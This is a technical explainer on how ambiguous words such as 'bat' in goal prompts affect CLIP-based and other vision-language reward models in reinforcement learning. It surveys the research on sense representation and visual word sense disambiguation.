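# Lexical ambiguity in goal prompts for vision-language reward models

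## What lexical ambiguity is, and how a sentence becomes a reward

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together that can score how well the two match. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers use such models as reward models. Someone writes a sentence stating what the agent should achieve (the goal prompt), the model scores how well a picture of the agent's situation matches it, and the learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to raise the score. This saves programming a reward by hand, but it makes the result depend on how the model represents the sentence. Many ordinary words are lexically ambiguous, which means they have more than one meaning, or sense.

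Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to pick up a baseball bat, and trains it on the prompt "a robot arm holding a bat". The baseball bat is on the table, but so is a rubber toy bat (the animal), which the engineer has forgotten about. The prompt fits a final picture of the arm holding either one, because it doesn't specify which bat the engineer meant. The arm will tend to learn whichever outcome the reward model scores higher, provided the arm can reach it.

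This is a thought experiment. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on a goal prompt with a known ambiguous word and recorded which sense the agent learned. The evidence covers the text encoder, the score, and the trained agent separately, so connecting them takes some inference.

### Kinds of unclear wording

"Bat" is a homonym because the club and the animal are unrelated meanings that happen to share a spelling. A polysemous word has related senses. In "a robot arm holding a mouse", the word "mouse" is polysemous because the computer mouse was named for its resemblance to the animal. Homonymy and polysemy are hard to separate because the distinction depends on word history and on which meanings speakers feel are related. The bank of a river and the bank that keeps money probably come from one Germanic root, yet most people now treat them as two words. The distinction matters less for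 a goal prompt than for a dictionary, because in both cases a picture can match one sense and not the other.

Vagueness and underspecification differ from lexical ambiguity. A vague prompt has one sense with no sharp boundary. In "A robot arm holding the baseball bat high above the table", a metre up is high and two centimetres is not, but people will disagree about some heights in between. An underspecified prompt also has one sense, but it leaves open something its author cares about. "A robot arm holding a baseball bat" is true whether the gripper closes on the handle or on the barrel, even if the engineer wanted the handle.

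One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the sentence can be true of a scene in one sense and false of the same scene in another.

| Kind | Goal prompt | Scene | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homonymy | "a robot arm holding a bat" | The gripper holds the rubber animal | True of the animal, false of the club |
| Polysemy | "a robot arm holding a mouse" | The gripper holds a computer mouse | True of the device, false of the rodent |
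| Vagueness | "a robot arm holding the baseball bat high above the table" | The bat is 30 cm up | No second sense to try; people disagree about the one there is |
| Underspecification | "a robot arm holding a baseball bat" | The gripper holds the barrel | Plainly true, and still not what the engineer wanted |

The test needs some care where one sense of a word contains another. "Drink" can mean any drink or only an alcoholic one, so "a robot arm pouring a drink" is true in both senses if the arm pours whisky, but in only one if it pours water. One scene is therefore not always enough to show that a word is unambiguous. A sentence can also pass the test when no single word causes the ambiguity. In "a robot arm touching the box with the bat", the bat may be the tool or the contents of the box. This is structural ambiguity, which is related to lexical ambiguity, and a reward model has to handle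 it too.

Writers on reward models do not distinguish strictly between these terms. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rewards that track a robot's progress through a task, warns that language can underspecify the physical details of progress, especially in long tasks with many interactions. A more detailed prompt can supply those missing details, but even a long prompt can leave the meaning of "bat" unresolved.

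### Reward, policy, and language before CLIP

At each time step of reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state, which for the arm consists of its joint angles and the positions of the two objects. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (usually just below 1) makes later rewards count for less. The reward defines the task, so if grabbing the rubber animal earns more reward, an algorithm that trains the arm to grab it is working correctly.

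Researchers recognized early on that rewards based on language would inherit its problems. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) observed that anyone who programs a reward for instructions has to write a full interpreter for the instruction language. For natural language, "with all its ambiguity and underspecification", this means solving fundamental problems of language understanding. They illustrated one instruction, "build an L-like shape from red blocks", with four different arrangements that all count as success. Even for their tiny artificial language of spatial relations, they had to decide whether a block in the top-right corner of a grid is *above* a block in the bottom-left corner. They chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to make every relation mean immediate adjacency.

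They trained a reward model on examples rather than programming that ruling into the agent's reward. The model learned to distinguish example goal states, each paired with its instruction, from the states the agent itself reached. The agent received a reward of 1 whenever the model estimated the probability of a goal state at more than one half. The examples conveyed the intended sense of "above" because every one of them showed adjacent blocks. The agent eventually succeeded 99.5% of the time. With 8,000 examples it succeeded only about 60% of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000.

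Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left" for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They listed incompleteness as one difficulty, since an instruction to jump over a snake may not mention that the agent must first walk up to it. They listed ambiguity and variation as another, but most of their examples show variation, such as "jump" and "hop", or a terse instruction and a detailed one. In these examples several wordings share one meaning, which is the reverse of the bat problem.

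The form of the reward protected their agent from misread instructions. The agent still received 1 from the game for reaching the real goal. The language score was added as a *potential-based* term, the discounted new score minus the previous one, $\gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$, where $f_t$ summarises the actions so far and $\phi$ is the network's score for how well they fit the instruction. Adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so a misreading could slow the agent down but not change its task.

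In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) gave their agent only a sentence and camera images, with no example goal states and no reward from the environment. They computed the reward with CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, by multiplying the embedding of the goal text with the embedding of the current image. An embedding is the vector that an encoder produces for an image or a text. The product alone worked as a reward for an inverted pendulum. It failed for "a yellow object close to a blue object", where the score rose as the objects approached each other but dropped at the image showing them closest together. Mahmoudieh and colleagues attributed this to CLIP's weakness with spatial relations and trained a modified model.

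For ambiguity, the important change is where a word's meaning comes from. In 2018 the examples supplied the sense, and in 2019 the game's own reward kept a wrong sense from doing lasting harm. With a bare CLIP reward, the sense of "bat" has to come from what CLIP learned in pretraining.

### Contrastive training and the CLIP reward

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs into the same space of vectors. Its training data are images with their captions. Training takes a batch of $N$ such pairs and poses a matching problem: for each image, which of the $N$ captions belongs to it, and for each caption, which image? Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss is

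$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. Lowering it pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, which is why the method has the name *contrastive*. Nothing in the loss requires the text encoder to settle on one sense of a word. The encoder only has to produce a vector that lies closer to the right picture than to the other pictures in the batch.

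Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the plain version of the reward that most later work cites, and used it to teach a simulated humanoid poses such as kneeling. Write $\mathbf{t}$ for the text encoder's embedding of the goal prompt $l$, and $\mathbf{x}_s$ for the image encoder's embedding of a picture of state $s$. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

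$$R(s) = \cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{x}_s) = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{x}_s}{|\mathbf{t}|\,|\mathbf{x}_s|}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the robot arm example, the text encoder turns "a robot arm holding a bat" into a vector once. As the arm moves, the program stores frames in a buffer. At regular intervals, the image encoder embeds a batch of stored frames, the program computes each frame's cosine similarity with the prompt's vector, and the learning algorithm uses these values as rewards to update the policy. The text encoder's interpretation of "bat" therefore stays fixed for the entire run. The program compares a frame of the gripper holding the club and a frame of it holding the toy with the same vector, and no later step checks which object the engineer meant.

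Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a refinement, goal-baseline regularisation, which needs a second prompt describing the scene with no goal in it. Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the unit-length embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the current image, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. Then

$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\|_2^2$$

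With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine, because $1-\tfrac12\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2 = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the formula discards more of the image content that is unrelated to the difference between the two prompts. That helps against irrelevant scenery but probably does little for ambiguity. With "a robot arm" as the baseline, the difference between the prompts is "holding a bat", so the ambiguous word "bat" is in the part that the projection keeps.

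Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the same similarities into a yes-or-no reward. They compared the goal with a set of other goals $l'$ and paid out only if it won clearly enough:

$$p_{o,l} = \frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}, \qquad r = 1 \text{ if } p_{o,l} > \beta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, $o$ is the current image and $\beta$ a threshold. This version could help the engineer a little, by luck. If the other goals happen to include "a robot arm holding a toy animal", a frame of the rubber bat should lose probability to that competitor. If they are all about cups and drawers, it will not. And since an episode in this set-up ends as soon as the reward reaches 1, a toy that clears the threshold counts as a finished task.

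Baumli and colleagues also found that, for an agent that opens apps on an Android phone, more descriptive prompts such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better policies than "Open [TASK]". They suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and seldom give orders. That is why the bat prompt is written as a caption rather than as an instruction like "pick up the bat".

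### Similarity, preference, and generated score

Cosine similarity is one of three common ways to get a reward from a vision-language model. The three methods differ in how often the model processes the sentence and in what other input the model receives with it.

The preference approach asks the model to compare. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe the usual recipe, which they adapt from a 2024 method called RL-VLM-F. The program draws two images at random from those the agent has already produced, puts them into a text prompt together with the goal description, and asks which one is closer to the goal; "no preference" is a permitted answer. A separate, smaller network $r_\psi$ then learns to give each image a number that reproduces the answers, under the Bradley-Terry model:

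$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\psi(A) - r_\psi(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that image $A$ wins the comparison with image $B$, and it depends only on the difference between their two numbers. In RL-VLM-F the output of $r_\psi$ is the reward. In the robot arm example, the vision-language model would process the word "bat" again for each pair, and eventually a pair would compare the club with the toy. The model's answer would settle the meaning of "bat" for that pair only. The network $r_\psi$ has no access to the sentence, so if the answers are inconsistent it will learn some blend of them.

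Müller and Kudenko use $r_\psi$ only as a potential, on top of a success signal from the environment. As in Goyal and colleagues' work, wrong labels then slow training but don't change the optimal policy. This requires an environment that can already detect success, and an engineer who has a detector for "the gripper holds the baseball bat" has largely solved the problem before writing the prompt.

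Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) criticize both embedding-based and preference-based methods. They argue that CLIP scores are noisy because simulated scenes look unlike CLIP's training images. Preference labels are less noisy, but an unknown share of them are wrong, and a reward network can overfit to those errors. Their method, *GoalLadder*, keeps a small pool of candidate images, has the model compare them repeatedly, gives each a chess-style rating, and rewards the agent for getting close to the top-rated image. With the two bats, that image would show one object or the other, so the agent would pursue only one reading at any given moment.

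In the remaining approach, a generative reward model takes in one or more images and the instruction and writes out a grade, a percentage or a verdict. RoboReward, for example, grades an episode from 1 to 5. In TOPReward, a closely related method, a frozen model is asked whether the task is complete, and the probability it gives the word "true" is the reward. Since these models process the scene and the sentence together, they could in principle detect that there are two bats on the table, but whether they use that information sensibly has to be tested.

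Some systems add a stage before scoring. In *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), one model splits the task into steps and describes what each looks like when complete, and a second model checks camera images against those descriptions. Given the engineer's prompt, the first model would probably choose a meaning for "bat" when it wrote the description, and the second would check images against that meaning. Across 75 simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for the best of five models that score overall progress. RoboStep also computes dense rewards from the simulator's internal state, so asking for verdicts doesn't explain the whole gap.

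All three approaches are in use in 2026, though not equally. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and describes a shift from similarity scores to preferences distilled from general models, and then to evaluators trained on large sets of robot data that include failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) gives much the same account. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, none of which is a plain CLIP similarity score. The 27 include specialised models such as RoboReward and TOPReward, and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

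Recent robot-learning work still uses contrastive rewards in several roles. *CoRe* (2026) keeps the CLIP score as a baseline. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses vision-language embeddings to produce some of the preference labels, which combines two of the approaches. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared recent ways of adapting contrastive models into reward models, using the same underlying network and data for each. They found that a simple triplet loss, which pulls a matching example closer than a mismatched one, beat the more elaborate objectives.

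Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, call the cosine score "widely adopted" and add a corrected version of it to a sparse task reward. They also tested the raw score on five tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, using unmodified CLIP to compare images from each task with all five instructions. Each image should have matched its own instruction best, but the scores showed only a weak tendency that way. The instructions, such as "door open" and "push", included nothing as obviously ambiguous as "bat". So a CLIP reward that favours the wrong object is not by itself evidence of lexical ambiguity, because the score can also be wrong when the wording would be clear to any person.

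## How the text encoder represents a word with several senses

CLIP's text encoder maps "a robot arm holding a bat" to the same vector whether the engineer meant the animal or the baseball bat, and no encoder could recover the intended sense from those words alone. The vector for an ambiguous prompt lies either near images of one sense or somewhere between the two, depending on the word and the sentence around it.

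*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the text encoder cannot differentiate between a word's senses when a class name is its only input. The paper classified photographs by embedding the name of each class and choosing the name most similar to the photograph. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. If both are named "crane", they get identical vectors and the classifier cannot tell them apart. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but without that context the word could just as well mean an athlete.

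"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" addresses ambiguous class names by putting them into a longer phrase, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet." It also reports that the simpler template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Together, the two techniques raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets.

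Those 5 points don't measure the value of disambiguation. "A photo of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane", so its gain must have another source, and Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's training captions were usually full sentences and rarely single words. Only phrases like "a type of pet" give the encoder information about the sense. Radford and colleagues report that these phrases helped, but give no separate figure for words like "boxer".

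Ambiguous names caused problems before CLIP. Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, found that half of ImageNet's word labels also name another concept in WordNet, a dictionary database organised by sense. "Cairn", for instance, names both a pile of stones and a breed of dog. In the word vectors they used, the nearest neighbours of "cairn" all related to stones and monuments, and classifiers did much worse on classes named by a word's secondary meaning. Those vectors were trained only on text, so a word's representation can lean towards one sense without any training on images.

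### How context enters the vector

CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts with a stored vector that is the same in every sentence. According to *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024), a language model's stored vector for "rock" lies about halfway between geological and musical terms. Self-attention layers then modify each token's vector using information from other tokens in the text.

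Text-only models separate a word's senses fairly well. *RAW-C* (2021) compared the vectors for "bat" in sentences such as "He saw the furry bat" and "He saw the wooden bat", using the language models BERT and ELMo. Across its set of ambiguous words, both models distinguished pairs of sentences that used a word in the same sense from pairs that used it in different senses. When the sentence doesn't make the sense clear, the vector may still be closer to one sense than another. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) found that BERT's vector for "lead" in "She has the lead" was slightly closer to words for an advantage than to words for the metal.

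Radford and colleagues masked the self-attention in CLIP's text encoder, so each position receives information only from earlier positions, unlike in BERT. The vector at "bat" is therefore the same in "a bat laying on the grass" as in "a bat". The encoder can combine information from "bat" and "grass" only from "grass" onward, and the last position is a marker that closes the text. CLIP projects the vector at that marker into the space it shares with images and uses the result as the embedding of the whole sentence.

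### Two bats in one picture

In 2022, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg noticed that DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, often drew both senses of an ambiguous word in one picture. For example, a prompt containing "bat" could produce both a baseball bat and the animal. They called this homonym duplication and saw it less often in smaller generators.

White and Cotterell (2022) suggested in *Schrödinger's Bat* that CLIP encodes an ambiguous word as a superposition, a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. A translation program working from such a vector would still have to output one French word, but a diffusion image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step guided by the text vectors, need not limit its output to one sense.

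White and Cotterell tested this on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. They first checked that it could generate images from a sum of encodings. They averaged the encodings of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and generated 30 images from the average. Over nine such pairs, 41.5% of the images showed both things, 35.2% only the first, 20% only the second and 3.3% neither. The number showing both ranged from 5 of 30 for "bear" and "hat" to 22 of 30 for "cat" and "tree". They reported only pairs where they had already seen the effect, so 41.5% is not an estimate for words in general. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead.

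Next they looked for the senses inside the vector of a single word. For "bat" the procedure went as follows.

1. They wrote eight groups of three sentences, each with one ambiguous sentence and one for each sense. In one group, "a bat in a box" went with a sentence that put a fruit bat in a cave and another that put a baseball bat in a shop.
2. They ran every sentence through CLIP and kept the vector at the word "bat".
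3. They compared the ambiguous vectors with their animal counterparts and, with a singular value decomposition, found the few directions that account for most of the difference.
4. They averaged the animal vectors' components along those directions and removed the overlap with the club vectors. This gave a vector $\mathbf{a}$ for the animal. The same steps with the roles exchanged gave a vector $\mathbf{c}$ for the club.

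To push a new prompt towards the club, they took its vector $\mathbf{v}$ at "bat", deleted everything lying in the plane of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and put back only the part of $\mathbf{c}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{a}$, rescaled to the length of $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{v} - \text{proj}_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{v} + \|\mathbf{c}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{c}_\perp}{\|\mathbf{c}_\perp\|}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_\perp = \mathbf{c} - \text{proj}_{\mathbf{a}}\,\mathbf{c}$$

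Stable Diffusion then drew from the edited encoding. The counts below are out of 30 images per prompt.

| Prompt | Sense the edit aims for | Only that sense, before | Only that sense, after | Both senses, before | Both senses, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a bat" | club | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| "a bat laying on the grass" | club | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| "a bat and a baseball fly through the air" | club | 4 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
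| "a boy holds a black bat" | club | 17 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
| "a seal on an envelope" | wax seal | 0 | 21 | 2 | 7 |
| "a crane surrounded by nature" | bird | 9 | 24 | 5 | 1 |

The edits plainly work, but it is less clear whether they show that the original vector was a sum of senses. White and Cotterell argue that it was, because the vector splits into a part inside the plane of the two senses and a part outside it. But any vector can be split this way for any plane. They also report that vectors from ambiguous sentences mostly had negative dot products with both sense directions, whereas a plain sum of the two senses should give positive ones. The safer reading is that each sense has a direction, and that adding this direction to the vector steers the picture.

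*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem about an older kind of word vector, which is the same in every sentence. The theorem concerns what would happen if each occurrence of an ambiguous word were replaced with a separate token for its sense and vectors were trained for those tokens. Under the paper's model of how text is generated, the ambiguous word's vector is a linear combination of the sense vectors. That makes superposition a natural guess for CLIP, but the theorem doesn't cover transformers, whose vectors change with context.

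White and Cotterell also used only one generator and a small, hand-picked sample of six words in 14 prompts. They chose examples that had produced duplication or in which the word's sense varied from image to image.

### Duplication in later generators

In 2025, open image generators still occasionally drew more than one sense of a word in the same image. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 single-word prompts to eleven open diffusion models, generated 50 images per word from each model, and asked crowd workers which senses they saw. The share of images with more than one sense ranged from 2.9% for CogView 4 to 7.0% for Playground 2.5. It also depended heavily on the word, at 57.4% for "diamond" and 1.1% for "mouse". Larger models did not combine senses more often, which is evidence against White and Cotterell's suggestion that small models drop the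 less likely sense because they lack capacity.

One of the eleven, Pixart Alpha, takes its text vectors from T5, a text-only language model, and still produced duplication in 5.5% of images. Duplication can therefore occur without CLIP, so finding it in a generator is weak evidence about CLIP's encoder in particular.

The senses rarely appear together in one image, which is more relevant to goal prompts. For the prompt "bat", 87.3% of images showed the animal, 38.5% showed Batman, and none showed a baseball bat. Kaskov and colleagues did not test closed commercial generators or autoregressive ones, which build an image piece by piece. No comparable test of the 2026 models seems to exist.

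### From word vectors to the sentence vector

This evidence applies only indirectly to rewards. Stable Diffusion receives the vectors at every position of the prompt, and White and Cotterell edited only the one at the ambiguous word. A CLIP reward uses only the embedding computed at the closing marker. Their edit comes after the encoder has finished, so applying it to "a robot arm holding a bat" would not change the reward. The claim that the sentence embedding mixes senses is an inference from the mixing in the word vector.

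The paper's own counts give some indirect evidence that positions after an ambiguous word also carry information that affects its sense. Because the encoder masks later words, the prompts "a bat" and "a bat and a baseball fly through the air" have the same vector at "bat". Yet the unedited images showed the animal alone in 30 cases for the short prompt and 22 for the long one, a difference that must come from later positions. The closing marker is one of those positions, but the counts don't show how much it contributes.

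Geometry gives another reason to expect a mixture. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, asked where the embedding of a text or image with two objects in it ought to lie. It should be close to the embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ of the two objects and far from those of all the others. So they looked for the unit vector $\mathbf{z}$ that maximizes

$$\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_2 - \sum_{j\ge 3}\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{e}_j = \mathbf{z}\cdot\Big(2\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2 - \sum_{j}\mathbf{e}_j\Big)$$

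If the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, the last sum is close to zero, and the best $\mathbf{z}$ points along $\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2$. When the two objects' vectors are at right angles, the cosine similarity of $\mathbf{z}$ with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Kang and colleagues use this to prove that no such space can also represent which attribute belongs to which object.

The proof for two-object text doesn't extend to a homonym such as "a bat", because Kang and colleagues set homonyms aside in their definitions and gave every concept its own wording. If "a bat" had to match pictures of animals and pictures of clubs, and nothing else, the same algebra would put it on the sum of the two. The assumption of even spread is also doubtful for real models, since *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes growing evidence that CLIP's embeddings cover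 meanings unevenly and cluster in some directions.

Practical results suggest that sentence embeddings remain useful when added together. Radford and colleagues successfully averaged the sentence embeddings from 80 templates, and *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026) blends the embedding of a dictionary definition with that of the original text. Neither study decomposes the embedding of an ambiguous sentence to check whether it contains both senses. That experiment would take little compute, but apparently nobody has published it.

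Using a single vector per sentence is a design choice, and there are alternatives. Kang and colleagues propose keeping the vectors of all tokens and image patches, and training a small network to score the grid of similarities between them. Alomari, Asgarov and Thomas (2026), in *Lenses*, give each image and caption several embeddings, though their aim is to separate literal from figurative readings of a picture. Either design could accommodate two senses of a word better than a single cosine similarity does, but neither was built to choose between them.

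### Why one sense dominates

Even if the embedding mixes a word's senses, they may not have equal weight. *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023), which describes an entry in a contest to match ambiguous words with pictures, reports that CLIP is biased towards more common senses. In some cases, adding phrases that pointed to the right picture did not change the result.

No study seems to have traced this lean to counts of captions, so the cause is an inference from the training loss. Take an idealised encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss. For a caption $c$ with embedding $\mathbf{v}$ and an image $x$ with embedding $\mathbf{u}$, a standard result for contrastive losses of this kind gives

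$$\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\tau} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x)} + k_c$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $k_c$ depends only on the caption. Now compare a picture of the animal with a picture of the club under the same caption. The constant cancels, and Bayes' rule turns the difference into

$$(\mathbf{u}_{\text{animal}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{club}})\cdot\mathbf{v} = \tau\,\log\frac{P(c\mid x_{\text{animal}})}{P(c\mid x_{\text{club}})}$$

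So the caption "a bat" is closer to whichever kind of picture people are more likely to describe in those words. That may not be the most common sense in English, or the one with the most photographs. Suppose people write "a bat" under one in ten pictures of the animal but only one in a hundred pictures of the club, because they usually write "baseball bat" or mention the player. At $\tau = 0.01$, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, the caption's cosine similarity would be about 0.023 higher with the animal pictures than with the club pictures. Real encoders have limited capacity and won't follow the formula exactly.

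Radford and colleagues' data collection probably didn't balance the senses of ambiguous words. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. This cap limits how far a common word can outnumber a rare one, but all the senses of "bat" count toward the same cap, in whatever proportion they appeared on the web.

Image generators show similarly lopsided results, although their own training adds to any effect of the encoder. Kaskov and colleagues found that "nail" always produced fingernails and never the fastener, and that "stitch" produced the cartoon character Stitch in 63.6% of images. The character is probably the sense of "stitch" with the most pictures online, although a dictionary would not list it first.

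By contrast, *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) measured the gap between CLIP's scores for matching and non-matching images and found, to its authors' surprise, that the gap was larger for words with more meanings. Common words tend to have more meanings and also appear in more training captions, which may fully explain the result. The comparison also used full captions, so the other words could have indicated which meaning was intended.

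The other words in a prompt shift the mixture of senses, but not reliably in the direction a person would expect. Stable Diffusion drew only the marine animal in 25 of 30 images for "a seal on an envelope". Adding "surrounded by nature" to "a crane" raised the number of images showing only the machine from 4 out of 30 to 16.

Position in the prompt also matters. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of informative captions, and retrieval got worse in every CLIP-type model it tested, even though the captions still fitted in the encoder's window. Those captions averaged about 47 tokens, so the effect may be smaller for a short goal prompt. Together with the masking, the result is still a reason to prefer "a wooden bat" to "a bat made of wood", because the clarifying word comes earlier and can change the vector at "bat" itself.

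The closest case to the engineer's prompt is "a boy holds a black bat", where the words before "bat" suggest a held object. Stable Diffusion drew only the baseball bat in 17 images, only the animal in 4 and both in 4. A prompt about a robot arm might favor the baseball bat less strongly, since photographs of boys with baseball bats are far more common than photographs of robot arms with them.

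## How well image-text models pick the intended sense

A goal prompt usually surrounds the ambiguous word with other words, which may help a reward model find the right sense. Researchers test this ability with visual word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the image that shows an ambiguous word's intended sense. Most of the evidence comes from a contest that Raganato, Calixto and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 1*.

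Each item in the contest has a target word, one or two context words and ten candidate images, one of them correct. With "coach" as the target and "passenger" as the context, the correct image shows the vehicle rather than someone who trains athletes. Annotators looked at an image and a definition, then chose context words that would identify the sense but would not be enough on their own to identify the image. At least one wrong image shows another sense of the target word. Other wrong images come from the same subject area as the correct one, such as a zebra when the target is "crane" (the bird), and some are unrelated.

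Let $r_i$ be the position of the correct image when a system sorts the ten candidates of item $i$ from best match to worst. The contest used two measures over its $N$ items:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i = 1], \qquad \text{mean reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Accuracy counts only the items where the model ranks the correct image first, while mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit when the correct image ranks lower. If the correct image comes first in one item, second in another and fourth in a third, accuracy is 33% and the mean reciprocal rank is about 0.58. Ranking ten images at random would give 10% and about 0.29 on average.

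The organisers' baseline was unmodified CLIP. It embedded the phrase and the ten images and chose the image with the highest cosine similarity, the same score a plain CLIP reward uses. On the 463 English items, its accuracy was 60.48% and its mean reciprocal rank was 0.7388. The best English entry, from Samsung Research China, reached 84.02% and 0.8956. That system collected definitions of the target word from several reference works, used a text-only model to select the one that fitted the context, and matched images with a larger CLIP model. Of the 46 entrants on the English test, 15 scored below the baseline.

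The 40% of items that CLIP got wrong include mistakes other than choosing the wrong sense, such as picking the zebra. Many of the target words are also rare. Yin and Huang (2023), in *HKUST at SemEval-2023 Task 1*, point out that these include Latin names of plants and animals, which probably appear in few of CLIP's training captions. The baseline is therefore only a rough guide to how CLIP would handle a common word like "bat" in a helpful context.

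### Inside one of the better systems

*OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* describes Sławomir Dadas's entry, which came sixth in English and third across the contest's three languages (English, Italian and Persian). Dadas removed the parts of the system one at a time to measure what each contributed.

The starting point was the cosine similarity between a phrase $c$ and an image $x$, minus a penalty for images that match every phrase:

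$$\text{score}(c,x) = \cos(c,x) - p(x), \qquad p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c_i\in C}\cos(c_i,x)\right)\frac{n(x)}{\max_j n(x_j)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of all phrases in the dataset and $n(x)$ is the number of items in which image $x$ is a candidate. Dadas added the penalty because some images had a high similarity to many phrases and ranked first in most of the items they appeared in. Since the penalty also grows with $n(x)$, part of its benefit may come from how often the organisers reused an image, a pattern that camera frames from a robot don't have.

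The next step was dictionary expansion. For "andromeda tree", the program looked up every sense of "andromeda" in WordNet and other dictionaries and chose the sense whose description best matched "tree". It then added names for that sense and related terms, including "japanese andromeda", "pieris japonica", "shrub" and "bush", and embedded the longer text.

The system also searched Wikipedia for the phrase and gave each candidate a second score, based on its closest match among the pictures in the top ten articles. A ranking model trained on the contest's training examples then combined all these scores. The English results were as follows.

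| Version of the system | Accuracy | Mean reciprocal rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.97% | 0.8588 |
| Without the penalty | 76.89% | 0.8523 |
| Without the ranking model | 75.80% | 0.8461 |
| Without Wikipedia | 75.59% | 0.8455 |
| Without dictionary expansion | 74.08% | 0.8372 |
| CLIP only | 68.03% | 0.7954 |

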